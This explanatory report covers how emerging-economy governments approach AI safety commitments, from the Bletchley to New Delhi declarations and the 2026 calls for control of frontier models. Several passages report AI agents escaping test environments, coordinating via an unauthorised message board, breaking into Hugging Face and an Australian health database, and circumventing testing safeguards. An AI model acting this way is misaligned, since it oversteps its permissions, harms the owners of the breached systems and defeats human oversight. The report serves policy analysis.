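# How Governments of Emerging Economies Approach AI Safety Commitments

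## The governments, the terms and the kinds of commitment

An AI safety commitment is a public promise by a government or company to do or refrain from something in order to reduce the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) causes serious harm. Governments make such promises at summits, at the United Nations and in their own laws. Most countries have emerging or developing economies, and nearly all of these are at a disadvantage on AI because the companies that build the most capable systems are based elsewhere. Kenya, India, Brazil and Barbados can sign or refuse commitments, pass laws and bargain, but foreign companies design and test the technology and can switch it off.

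### Which countries

In its *Statistical Appendix* (April 2026), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) classes 43 economies as advanced and the other 154 as "emerging market and developing". In 2025 those 154 had 86.1% of the world's people and 60.1% of its output at purchasing power parity (adjusted for price differences between countries), but only 38.8% of its exports.

The IMF says it applies no strict criteria, and some of the results look odd. It classes Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Poland as emerging, and Singapore and South Korea as advanced. Countries in the emerging group also differ greatly in wealth. Its 58 low-income members, including Kenya and Nigeria, have a fifth of the world's people but produce 4.5% of its output, so we can infer little about what Malawi can afford to promise on AI from what the Emirates can.

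"Global South" covers broadly the same countries, but it is a political name that governments use when they want to act together, and nobody keeps a membership list. The Group of 77 does have members. It grew out of a joint declaration by 77 developing countries at a UN trade conference in Geneva in 1964, and has kept its name while growing to 134 countries. The United Nations' *Groups of Member States* describes it as an organisation for promoting its members' collective economic interests and strengthening their position in negotiations. Its membership doesn't match the IMF's list. Singapore belongs to the group although the IMF counts it as advanced, and Mexico and Türkiye are emerging economies outside the group.

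The IMF's list is the most practical of the three for counting signatures, because it puts every country in one group or the other, apart from a few that are not IMF members, such as Cuba and North Korea. Leaders and ministers of 20 governments, along with the president of the European Commission, had signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) when it came out on 21 September. On the IMF's list, seven of the 20 governments run emerging economies: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Counting by the Global South instead would give eight if Singapore were included.

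### Who has the computing power

Training and running advanced AI takes very large numbers of specialised chips, known as "compute". According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates published by the research group Epoch AI on 27 October 2026, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. India, Brazil and the whole of Africa share the remaining 18% or so with all other countries, including those of Europe, Japan and the Gulf states.

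AI compute is concentrated in ownership as well as location. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. A data centre in Johannesburg or São Paulo may well belong to one of them, so a government can have chips on its soil without having much say over their use.

The training of frontier models is even more concentrated. The commentator Dror Poleg, using Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute. The database covers only selected models and doesn't measure everything a country can do with AI. India and the United Arab Emirates, for example, have organisations that train their own large models, though neither country has a developer at the frontier.

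The IMF counts China as an emerging economy, with 17.5% of the world's people and 19.6% of its output. At the United Nations, China works alongside the developing countries' bloc, which the UN lists as the "Group of 77 and China". It is the main exception among emerging economies because it is also one of the two countries that build frontier AI. When Kenya or Brazil endorses testing AI models before release, the tests apply to foreign companies, whereas tests that China endorses may apply to its own.

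But the United States restricts China's purchases of advanced chips, a grievance that other emerging economies recognise. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. It also estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought compute equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute China has. In its diplomacy, China therefore speaks both as a supplier of advanced AI and as a country whose own supply of chips others try to cut off.

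For the other governments, a promise about frontier safety is easy to make and hard to carry out. South Africa sacrifices no domestic industry by asking for tests before release, but it also has no domestic developer that it could order to submit models for testing. Its officials would also learn little from public information. Companies now make over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, and for the most capable systems they increasingly withhold the training code, the size of the datasets and the number of parameters (the values that a model learns in training). For a government in this position, the greater harm from a safety rule would come later and indirectly, if the rule delayed or restricted its country's access to the technology.

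### What the words mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model at the frontier in 2024 no longer qualifies, though people may keep using it for years, perhaps especially where money is short. A rule that covers only frontier models can therefore miss much of the AI that people in poorer countries encounter.

AI safety means preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. Some governments also use the term for bias, the exclusion of people a system serves badly, and dependence on foreign suppliers. The choice of definition matters in practice because these harms differ in where the fault lies and who can notice it.

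Loss of control was the dominant term in 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, uses it for cases where people cannot count on being able to steer an AI system that acts on its own, keep it within limits or shut it down. The panel's main example is a breach at Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models. According to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), AI agents broke into the platform between May and July 2026, during a test that OpenAI was running. (An agent is software that carries out tasks for a user on its own, whereas a chatbot waits for the next question.) The agents had escaped their test environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

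In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal (one that differs from what the people in charge intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He says all three were present in this incident. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it warns that stopping this incident gives no assurance about more capable agents.

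In misuse, a user intends harm and the system does what the user asks. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gave the example of developing biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio told the same meeting that the three major threats were misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power. Of these, the concentration of power is closest to what governments outside the United States and China tend to worry about.

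An AI model can cause harm in a local language even if it hasn't gone rogue and nobody is misusing it. Suppose a clinic in northern Nigeria buys a chatbot that its developer tested mainly in English. A mother types a question in Hausa, the model misreads the word that gives her child's age, and the reply recommends an adult dose. A Hausa-speaking nurse would have found this error in an afternoon, but the developer's English tests would have missed it. A government without a laboratory can look for this kind of harm itself. For harms such as an escaped agent or a weapons recipe, the developer holds most of the evidence.

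Almost every text on the subject also uses the words "trust" and "accountability". Trust is the willingness of people and governments to rely on a system, and the usual proposal for earning it is independent evaluation, meaning tests by people who do not work for the developer. Accountability means the rules for who must explain, stop, repair or pay for harm once it has happened.

The Hugging Face breach shows why the second word is contentious. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and set aside ordinary corporate liability. The Panel itself says that the immediate lesson was neglect of basic cybersecurity, so the disagreement is narrower than the title implies. It still matters a good deal for countries without frontier developers. Few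 of them can do the research needed if the problem lies in how companies train their models, but all of them have courts that could apply liability law if it lies in how a company behaved.

### Why safety rose on the agenda in 2026

In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, compared with five four years earlier. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of the week by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports these figures. They count any mention of AI, including appeals for a share of the technology, and the UN's own summary listed "equitable access" alongside control and accountability among the main themes. The figures therefore show widespread attention to AI but don't measure how many governments were worried about safety.

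The incidents explain much of the worry. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that the meeting was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, and that executives from three leading AI companies briefed it. Two days earlier, the leaders who signed the call for control had justified it by saying that AI systems had been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". These are all failures of control, and the passage doesn't mention other kinds of failure, such as a chatbot giving bad advice in Hausa.

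The targets in the two best-known cases, Hugging Face and the Australian government, were also in advanced economies. A president of Kenya or Kazakhstan who signed was reacting to what might happen at home, judging from cases abroad.

### Kinds of commitment, from weakest to strongest

Commitments on AI range from a company's own word to a treaty. The table runs in rough order of legal force.

| Kind | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
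|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The company, by its own word | Bad publicity; in some countries, a consumer-protection case if the promise misled customers |
| Political declaration | The signing governments, politically but not legally | Criticism from other signers |
| Leaders' call | Nobody in law; the signers mostly ask others to act | Nothing; others are free to ignore a request |
| General Assembly resolution | The UN's own bodies and budget; for states it is a recommendation | No penalty for a state |
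| National law | Everyone under the state's jurisdiction, which can include foreign companies that sell there | Fines, orders to stop, damages, exclusion from the market |
| Treaty | The states that ratify it | Claims by other parties, countermeasures, and whatever procedure the treaty lays down |

The first three have no legal force, so the order of those three is mostly a matter of convention. One document can also be two kinds of commitment at once. Six governments and ten companies signed the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, which makes it a political declaration for France and a company pledge for Microsoft. Bahrain was the only emerging economy among the six governments.

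The Paris signers promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. In a country without such an authority, there are no standards to comply with. Because standards can be "recognised", a government could adopt another country's instead of writing its own, but it would then depend on that country's judgement of what is safe.

The September call is looser. Its signers ask companies to develop safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an international institution. Only a law could make the testing mandatory. Some of the requests apply to the signers themselves, as governments and UN members, but there is no deadline and no way to tell whether anyone has met them.

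Under the UN Charter, General Assembly resolutions can only recommend action to member states, but they can create bodies and spend money within the organisation. Resolution 79/325, of August 2025, set up the Scientific Panel. A year later, the Panel's first brief gave governments without laboratories an interpretation of the Hugging Face breach that didn't come from OpenAI. The Security Council can take decisions that bind every member state, but its September meeting was a briefing.

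Whether a treaty or a national law ranks higher in the table depends on whose behaviour is at issue. A treaty ranks above a statute in that a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking the treaty, and a new government is still bound by it. But treaties bind states, and normally apply to companies only through domestic law. If every country agreed to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, the sort of narrow agreement that Amodei proposed to the Security Council, the ban would normally apply to a laboratory in California only once the United States had put it into domestic law. Because a statute applies to companies directly, it is probably the stronger instrument for a government that wants to change what a foreign developer does this year, provided that the government has a regulator able to enforce it and a market the developer would not want to lose.

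## The summit declarations from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments have issued declarations on AI at four international summits: Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). None of the declarations is legally binding. At Bletchley Park, 13 countries that the IMF counts as emerging economies endorsed a warning about catastrophic harm. In New Delhi, more than 50 emerging economies endorsed a declaration that does not contain the word "risk".

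### Bletchley Park: a warning about frontier models

The British government called the first summit on the dangers of frontier AI, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) recognises a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, which could come from deliberate misuse or unintended failures of control. The countries were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

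The 13 emerging economies were Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. Mexico and South Africa are not on the list.

These governments' promises were much milder than their fears. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks, develop policies based on those risks, support a research network and meet again in 2024. They placed responsibility for testing on the developers of frontier models. The promise most likely to cost Kenya or Chile money was to develop "relevant public sector capability", which in practice means officials who can judge an AI system. Even here, the signers allowed for differences in "national circumstances".

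Development was on the agenda from the first summit, at Bletchley Park. The signers welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity, and they agreed that countries should consider the importance of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation. Nobody offered money or chips, but China, India and the United States all accepted a declaration that covered both catastrophic risk and the development gap.

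### Seoul: the promise to define thresholds

Governments signed at two levels in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries, all advanced economies, and the European Union agreed on the declaration of the AI Seoul Summit (2024). The same group signed a statement of intent to coordinate their publicly backed research institutes' work on AI safety, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

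Emerging economies joined a day later, at the ministerial level. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists ministers from 27 countries, 12 of them emerging economies, and a representative of the European Union. The list includes Mexico but not Brazil or China. Without China, the statement covered no emerging economy with its own frontier developers.

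The ministers were more specific than the Bletchley signers about what would count as a severe risk. One example was a model that could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons. Another was a model that could evade human oversight by deceiving people, bypassing its safeguards or copying itself without permission.

They then made the most specific promise of the series. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without measures to reduce it. They also planned to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. They said they aimed to develop proposals before the Paris summit, less than nine months away.

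Setting a threshold takes several decisions. For biological weapons, someone has to choose a dangerous task, such as planning the production of a pathogen, and design a test of how much the model helps an untrained person with it. Someone also has to decide how much help is too much and what the developer must do if the model exceeds that limit, such as add safeguards and test it again, or else keep it off the market.

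Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set the levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and governments would work together to determine where risks become severe. The day before, sixteen AI companies had agreed to set these levels in the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They also promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

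Only some of these clauses applied to a government with no laboratory. The ministers recognised a role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions", which did not apply to Rwanda because no such models were developed there. But they also recognised a role in establishing frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models on the market or in use in their countries, and Rwandans use such models. The ministers added that testing methods need to take account of cultural and linguistic diversity. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Swahili, so Kenya's testers could have helped to set a threshold by identifying failures that a Californian laboratory might overlook.

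Neither of the later declarations contains a threshold, a proposal for one or a report on the work. The ministers had set up no procedure for reporting progress, so officials in Jakarta or Nairobi could have contributed without their work appearing in these texts. The lack of a record is therefore weak evidence about any single government, but much better evidence about the group, which set itself a date and then issued a Paris statement that didn't mention the task.

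Dangerous-capability thresholds were still discussed outside the summit declarations. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes an international report on AI safety that Yoshua Bengio presented in New Delhi. The report covers these thresholds and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer states in advance what it will do if a model reaches a certain capability.

### Paris: safety as one priority among several

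France renamed the event an "action" summit and widened the agenda. The AI Action Summit statement (2025), which is separate from the Paris Call of November 2026, uses the word "risk" once, where the signers committed to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "noted" the voluntary commitments made there, but did not renew them. The statement leaves out biological weapons and loss of control, which earlier declarations had covered.

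The signers listed wider access to AI first among their priorities, as a way to reduce digital divides. They also wanted to avoid market concentration and affirmed that countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies". These are the concerns of countries that buy AI from abroad and fear being locked in. The most practical result was a Public Interest AI Platform, through which its founding members would support shared data, computing power, training and technical assistance. The statement includes no funding figure for the platform. France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

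More than 20 emerging economies signed. Brazil and China returned as signatories, and South Africa, Morocco, Senegal, Kazakhstan and Thailand signed for the first time. Türkiye, Saudi Arabia and the Philippines, which had signed in Seoul, are not on the list published by Canada's government. That list includes 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60, while CSIS counts 61. The Commission's signature was a useful signal, but it doesn't commit the African Union's member states.

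The two best-known refusals to sign came from rich countries, the United States and the United Kingdom. The United Kingdom had hosted the original summit, and its spokesperson complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance". The Brazilian or Indonesian government could reasonably have concluded that the summits no longer had an agreed purpose and that the next host would be free to choose one.

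### New Delhi: India moves from safety to impact

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi, which Prime Minister Narendra Modi had announced while he was in Paris. According to Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, Modi aimed to put the priorities of emerging and developing economies at the centre of the debate. The word "impact" in the summit's name stood for practical uses, fair access and results for development. Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) notes that it was the first summit of the series in the Global South.

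India's ministers put AI safety second to its benefits but did not reject it, and India had signed all three earlier texts. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the information technology minister, said countries should look for shared ways to reduce the risks once they had harnessed the benefits, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Brookings attributes the wider change of emphasis to a desire in much of the world to take part in AI and a fear that cost, regulation or poorly suited systems would shut people out.

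India also had self-interested reasons, though these don't make its concern for poorer countries insincere. It wanted investment, and Nolan's headline credits the summit with a "$200 billion boost". It wanted to show off its public digital services and software industry. It had already chosen voluntary guidelines over a general AI law at home, so a declaration full of voluntary frameworks, which it thought good for the Global South, also suited its own policy.

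India chose to host a large summit, admitting about 300,000 people in New Delhi, whereas the Bletchley summit had been closed. S. Krishnan, the senior official at the information technology ministry, called this a deliberate effort to democratise the summit. The government's magazine New India Samachar (2026) reports that 250,946 people took a "Responsible AI Pledge" within 24 hours, setting a Guinness World Record. In *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, Perrigo (2026) describes the event as both a trade fair and a diplomatic meeting in equal measure, with blocked roads, long queues and a hall more than half empty when the heads of the leading AI companies spoke. Organisers removed a university from the exhibition after it presented a Chinese-made robot dog as an Indian invention.

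Sam Altman of OpenAI told the audience that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought artificial general intelligence was possible within five years. The governments' declaration doesn't mention either prospect.

### Seven pillars and their voluntary initiatives

The final text of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has seven pillars, which it calls "chakras", each with at least one initiative. The verbs that the governments chose for these initiatives matter because, in diplomatic usage, to "take note" of something is to acknowledge that it exists without approving it.

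| Pillar | Initiative | What the endorsers did |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to basic AI resources | Took note |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another | Took note |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a guidance note | Recognised its development |
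| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Took note |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging experience of AI adoption | Took note of its development |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling workers and a playbook on workforce development | Took note |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles for efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure | Recognised that the principles would guide them; took note of the playbook |

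The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk", "safety", "harm" or "frontier". The Bletchley and Seoul texts each use "risk" well over a dozen times. Counting words is a crude method, but here it matches the content. In the passage on secure and trusted AI, governments recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that "enable innovation". Security often means protecting a system from attackers, so a secure model can still give the wrong dose of a medicine when it answers in Hausa.

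The Trusted AI Commons could help with that kind of failure. A health ministry with two engineers cannot write its own benchmarks, but it could save months of work by downloading a good set and adapting it to local languages. However, somebody has to write the tests and replace them as models improve, and the declaration names no institution or budget for this.

Governments settled the substance of the New Delhi declaration more than a week before the summit's plenary opened. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a confidential working paper of 10 February, contains a version marked "revised". The Council circulated the same wording again on 13 February so that the European Commission could endorse it. Before the final text was issued, the drafters corrected some grammar and spelling, removed a blank space for the number of countries and filled in the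 list of endorsers. Any bargaining over substance therefore took place before 10 February, and ministers in New Delhi had only to decide whether to endorse the text.

### The companies' two commitments

Separately, India announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary commitments by leading international AI companies and Indian developers. The first is to work together to produce evidence for policymakers about how people use AI in the real world. The second, Perrigo reports, is to build mechanisms to improve how AI performs in under-represented languages.

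These are useful to a government without a laboratory. Only the companies can see at scale what people in Lagos or Dhaka ask their models, and better performance in Bengali would prevent some harm. The usefulness of the usage data will depend largely on whether a ministry can examine it directly or receives only a company's summary.

The New Delhi commitments differ in subject from the Seoul commitments of 2024, in which companies promised to assess severe risks and to hold back a model if they could not reduce them. According to Perrigo, the New Delhi commitments make no overt mention of the earlier efforts to coordinate government action on AI risks. This omission did not cancel the Seoul promises, but India used its moment of influence over the companies to make other requests. That was probably a rational choice for a country with 22 official languages and a very large number of users,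 but it left dangerous capabilities for the companies and their home governments to address.

### Who signed which text

The official lists for twelve of the larger or more active emerging economies look like this.

| Government | Bletchley Park 2023 | Seoul ministers 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
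| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mexico | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rwanda | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Türkiye | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Six of the twelve countries signed all the declarations. Türkiye is unusual in having signed the two that deal mainly with risk but neither of those that deal mainly with access and growth. South Africa signed only the Paris declaration. The lists of signatories don't include reasons, so a country may be missing because it objected, because it wasn't interested or because its minister didn't travel.

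A government that did not endorse the New Delhi declaration may still care about AI safety. Of the seven emerging economies whose leaders called for control of frontier models in September 2026, four (Bahrain, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye) did not endorse it.

The published totals for New Delhi differ because India kept the list open. On Friday 20 February Vaishnaw expected at least 70 signatories. India then held the text back for a day to collect more, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. When the text came out on Saturday, the minister counted 86 countries and two international organisations, as Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports. An early official list from the AI Impact Summit has 89 names, including Bangladesh. By 24 February Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91, the figure in IANS's *91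 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

Colombia endorsed later still. The longest official list has 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Headlines about "88 countries" therefore count two organisations as countries. The rise from 70 endorsers to 92 also suggests that endorsement required little of governments, since they could join days after the meeting, when the wording was already settled.

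### Did the wider agenda empty the declarations of safety?

Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, called the New Delhi declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She argued that so many governments, especially the United States, could endorse it because the AI industry had no reason to object. Amnesty International objected that governments and companies still use AI for predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated decisions about welfare, and argued that voluntary pledges cannot replace enforceable rules, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026).

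DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) found that the New Delhi summit produced no specific commitments on enforceable safety standards or a shared research agenda, and no concrete mechanisms against bias, misuse of surveillance or job losses. In the summit's defence, it also points out that the earlier meetings did not aim at binding standards either. That does not excuse the New Delhi text's lack of specifics, because the Seoul statement was also voluntary and its signers still named particular dangers and set themselves a deadline.

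The better defence is that the summit included governments that earlier summits had left out. Three African countries took part at Bletchley Park, and twelve endorsed the New Delhi text. Bangladesh, Egypt, Ethiopia and Tanzania, which together have several hundred million people, had signed none of the earlier declarations. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing organisation Humane Intelligence, also liked the summit's framing. She told Perrigo that no credible summit in the West would have chosen "Welfare for all, Happiness of all" as its slogan, and that she liked being able to talk seriously about welfare and flourishing.

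This defence works only if the new governments would have refused to sign a stronger text, and there is little evidence that they would have. Seoul's statement was the most specific of the four, and Brazil and China did not sign it, which fits the idea that more specific texts attract fewer signatures. But this is a single case, and neither government's reasons are on record. On the other hand, 13 emerging economies accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley Park, and most of the language on risk disappeared in Paris, when a rich country was hosting, a year before India did.

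The declaration's thin text probably owes more to India's wish for as many signatures as possible, and for American participation in particular, than to any demand from Ethiopia or Bolivia that it leave out safety. In New Delhi the White House official Michael Kratsios said that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI", but his government endorsed a summit declaration for the first time since Seoul. China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel also endorsed it, and a host seeking agreement from all these governments cannot ask for much. India's ties with Washington kept growing, and in November 2026 it signed a declaration with the United States and eight other countries on securing AI supply chains, as Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports.

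The newcomers also got little in return, and India did not trade safety promises for chips or money. The declaration's language on development is as soft as its language on security. Governments took note of a charter on access to AI resources, but the declaration does not specify an amount of computing power, create a fund or set a date for providing access.

Participants still discussed safety at the summit. Brookings describes panels on evaluation and transparency that covered how quickly new models outgrow existing tests, and it concludes that safety persists as a practical problem of testing and standards. Engineers can do much of that work without a declaration, but it is less clear who will pay for it in countries whose governments have promised only to take note.

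Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, doubts that the text matters much. He told Perrigo that frontier development happens in the United States and to a small extent in China, so other governments have little leverage to force a global conversation. He may well be right about thresholds and dangerous capabilities. But the practices on Amnesty's list involve policing, surveillance and welfare systems, which governments buy and run themselves. India or Kenya could promise limits on these without owning any advanced chips, so a lack of leverage over frontier developers doesn't explain why the endorsers left those limits out too.

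## The 2026 calls for control of frontier models

The warnings about frontier AI that had dropped out of the summit declarations returned seven months after the New Delhi summit. Between 21 September and 23 November 2026, Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier models, France gathered governments and AI companies behind a similar declaration, and a summit in Barbados issued a call to action. Seven emerging economies signed the Finland–Norway text at its launch, at least two signed the French one, and the Barbados one appears to have no signatures. Most of the clauses call for action by companies or by the governments with power over them. Kenya and Sierra Leone therefore gave up little by signing, and the texts give them no way to make anyone comply.

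### What the Finland–Norway Call asks for

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models two days before the UN Security Council's meeting on AI. The text Stubb published is about a page long and contains one request to companies, one to governments and regional organisations, and one to UN members.

Under the Call, companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with "sufficient access to assess risks" for qualified evaluators. Access matters because an evaluator who can only type questions into the public version of a model will learn less than one who can also test it with the safeguards switched off. But no company signed the Call, and a company can't make a test legally mandatory for itself. The governments of the United States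 and China are best placed to mandate testing, but they didn't sign either. Kenya could make testing a legal condition of selling a model there, but the Call doesn't ask its signers to legislate.

The request to governments does apply to the signers, who are to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and ensure that countries in all regions have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". Moldova can read the last phrase as a promise of help and Germany as a duty to provide it, although the text doesn't divide the signers into givers and receivers or mention money. The preamble adds that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Such language may have made the Call easier for African and Asian leaders to sign.

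The Call says UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Ministers from Kenya, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere planned in Seoul in 2024 to propose thresholds within nine months, but the Call still doesn't define any. Someone would also have to tell the institution when a model crossed one, and the developer would normally know first. The Call doesn't propose letting the institution stop a model, but an invitation to the meeting would still help a government that now learns of such events from the news.

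The Call contains no request to slow AI development, though its two initiators came closer to that in their own remarks. In the President of the Republic of Finland's press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), Stubb says that countries can compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation is the right choice. Støre says in the same release that the most advanced models must develop at a speed that lets people keep control of them. The other leaders signed only the Call, so their signatures are not evidence that Kazakhstan or South Africa favours pacing.

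### Who signed it and who stayed away

The 22 people who signed at the launch represented 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the presidents of Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova and South Africa and the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. These seven countries are less than 5% of the emerging economies on the IMF's list, while 30% of advanced economies signed (13 of 43). Türkiye is the most populous of the seven, with roughly 85 million people. India, China, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil did not sign.

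The Call remains open to other leaders. A day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. Another country may have joined by then, or the count may include Finland twice because both its president and its prime minister signed. The Finnish page lists only the launch names, so those 20 countries are the confirmed signers.

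According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly that week, compared with three in 2017. More than a hundred of them, however, did not sign the Call at its launch.

The Call gives the same reasons for all its signers, and Stanciuc gives none for the governments that did not sign, so any explanation of a particular government's decision is inference. India had obtained agreement in February to "industry-led voluntary measures" and has its own model developers, and mandatory testing would fit poorly with both. China has laboratories that a verification institution would want to inspect. Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have no frontier laboratory to protect. They may have disagreed with the text, preferred to wait for the UN's own process, or not heard from Helsinki and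 Oslo in time.

Stanciuc also lists the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Japan among those that had not signed, so the absences do not show a refusal by the Global South. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement himself during his country's G20 presidency. Seven weeks later France, Britain and Japan signed the Paris Call, which covers much of the same ground, so their absence in September can't have reflected a settled objection to control. The same may be true of Indonesia or Brazil.

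### The Paris Call and its clauses

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that about 50 people took part, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The main difference from September is that companies signed too. They included OpenAI and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into during a test.

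The table follows the full text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The last column gives an assessment of what each clause would require of the government of a country with no frontier developer, such as Sierra Leone.

| Subject | Who promises what | What a state without a laboratory would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and risk management | Governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework | Send someone to the talks |
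| Test results | All agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository | Publish its own tests, if it runs any |
| Safety standards | All commit to comply with standards that national authorities set or recognise | Have an authority that sets or recognises some |
| Large-scale damage | Governments recognise the need for laws that clarify responsibility | Nothing by any date |
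| Disclosure, outside evaluation and shutdown | Developers commit to these, with conditions | Nothing |
| Incident reports | All recognise the value of better reporting | Nothing definite |
| Whistleblowers | Governments commit to secure and confidential channels | Set up a channel and protect the people who use it |

For a government that has to rely on public information, the most useful part is the developers' promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep this promise fully, a ministry in Freetown will be able to read information that companies have increasingly withheld.

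The developers' promise on outside evaluation is much weaker. They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never admitted an outside evaluator could claim to be following its existing practice. The September Call asked for mandatory testing and sufficient access without these conditions, but no company had signed it.

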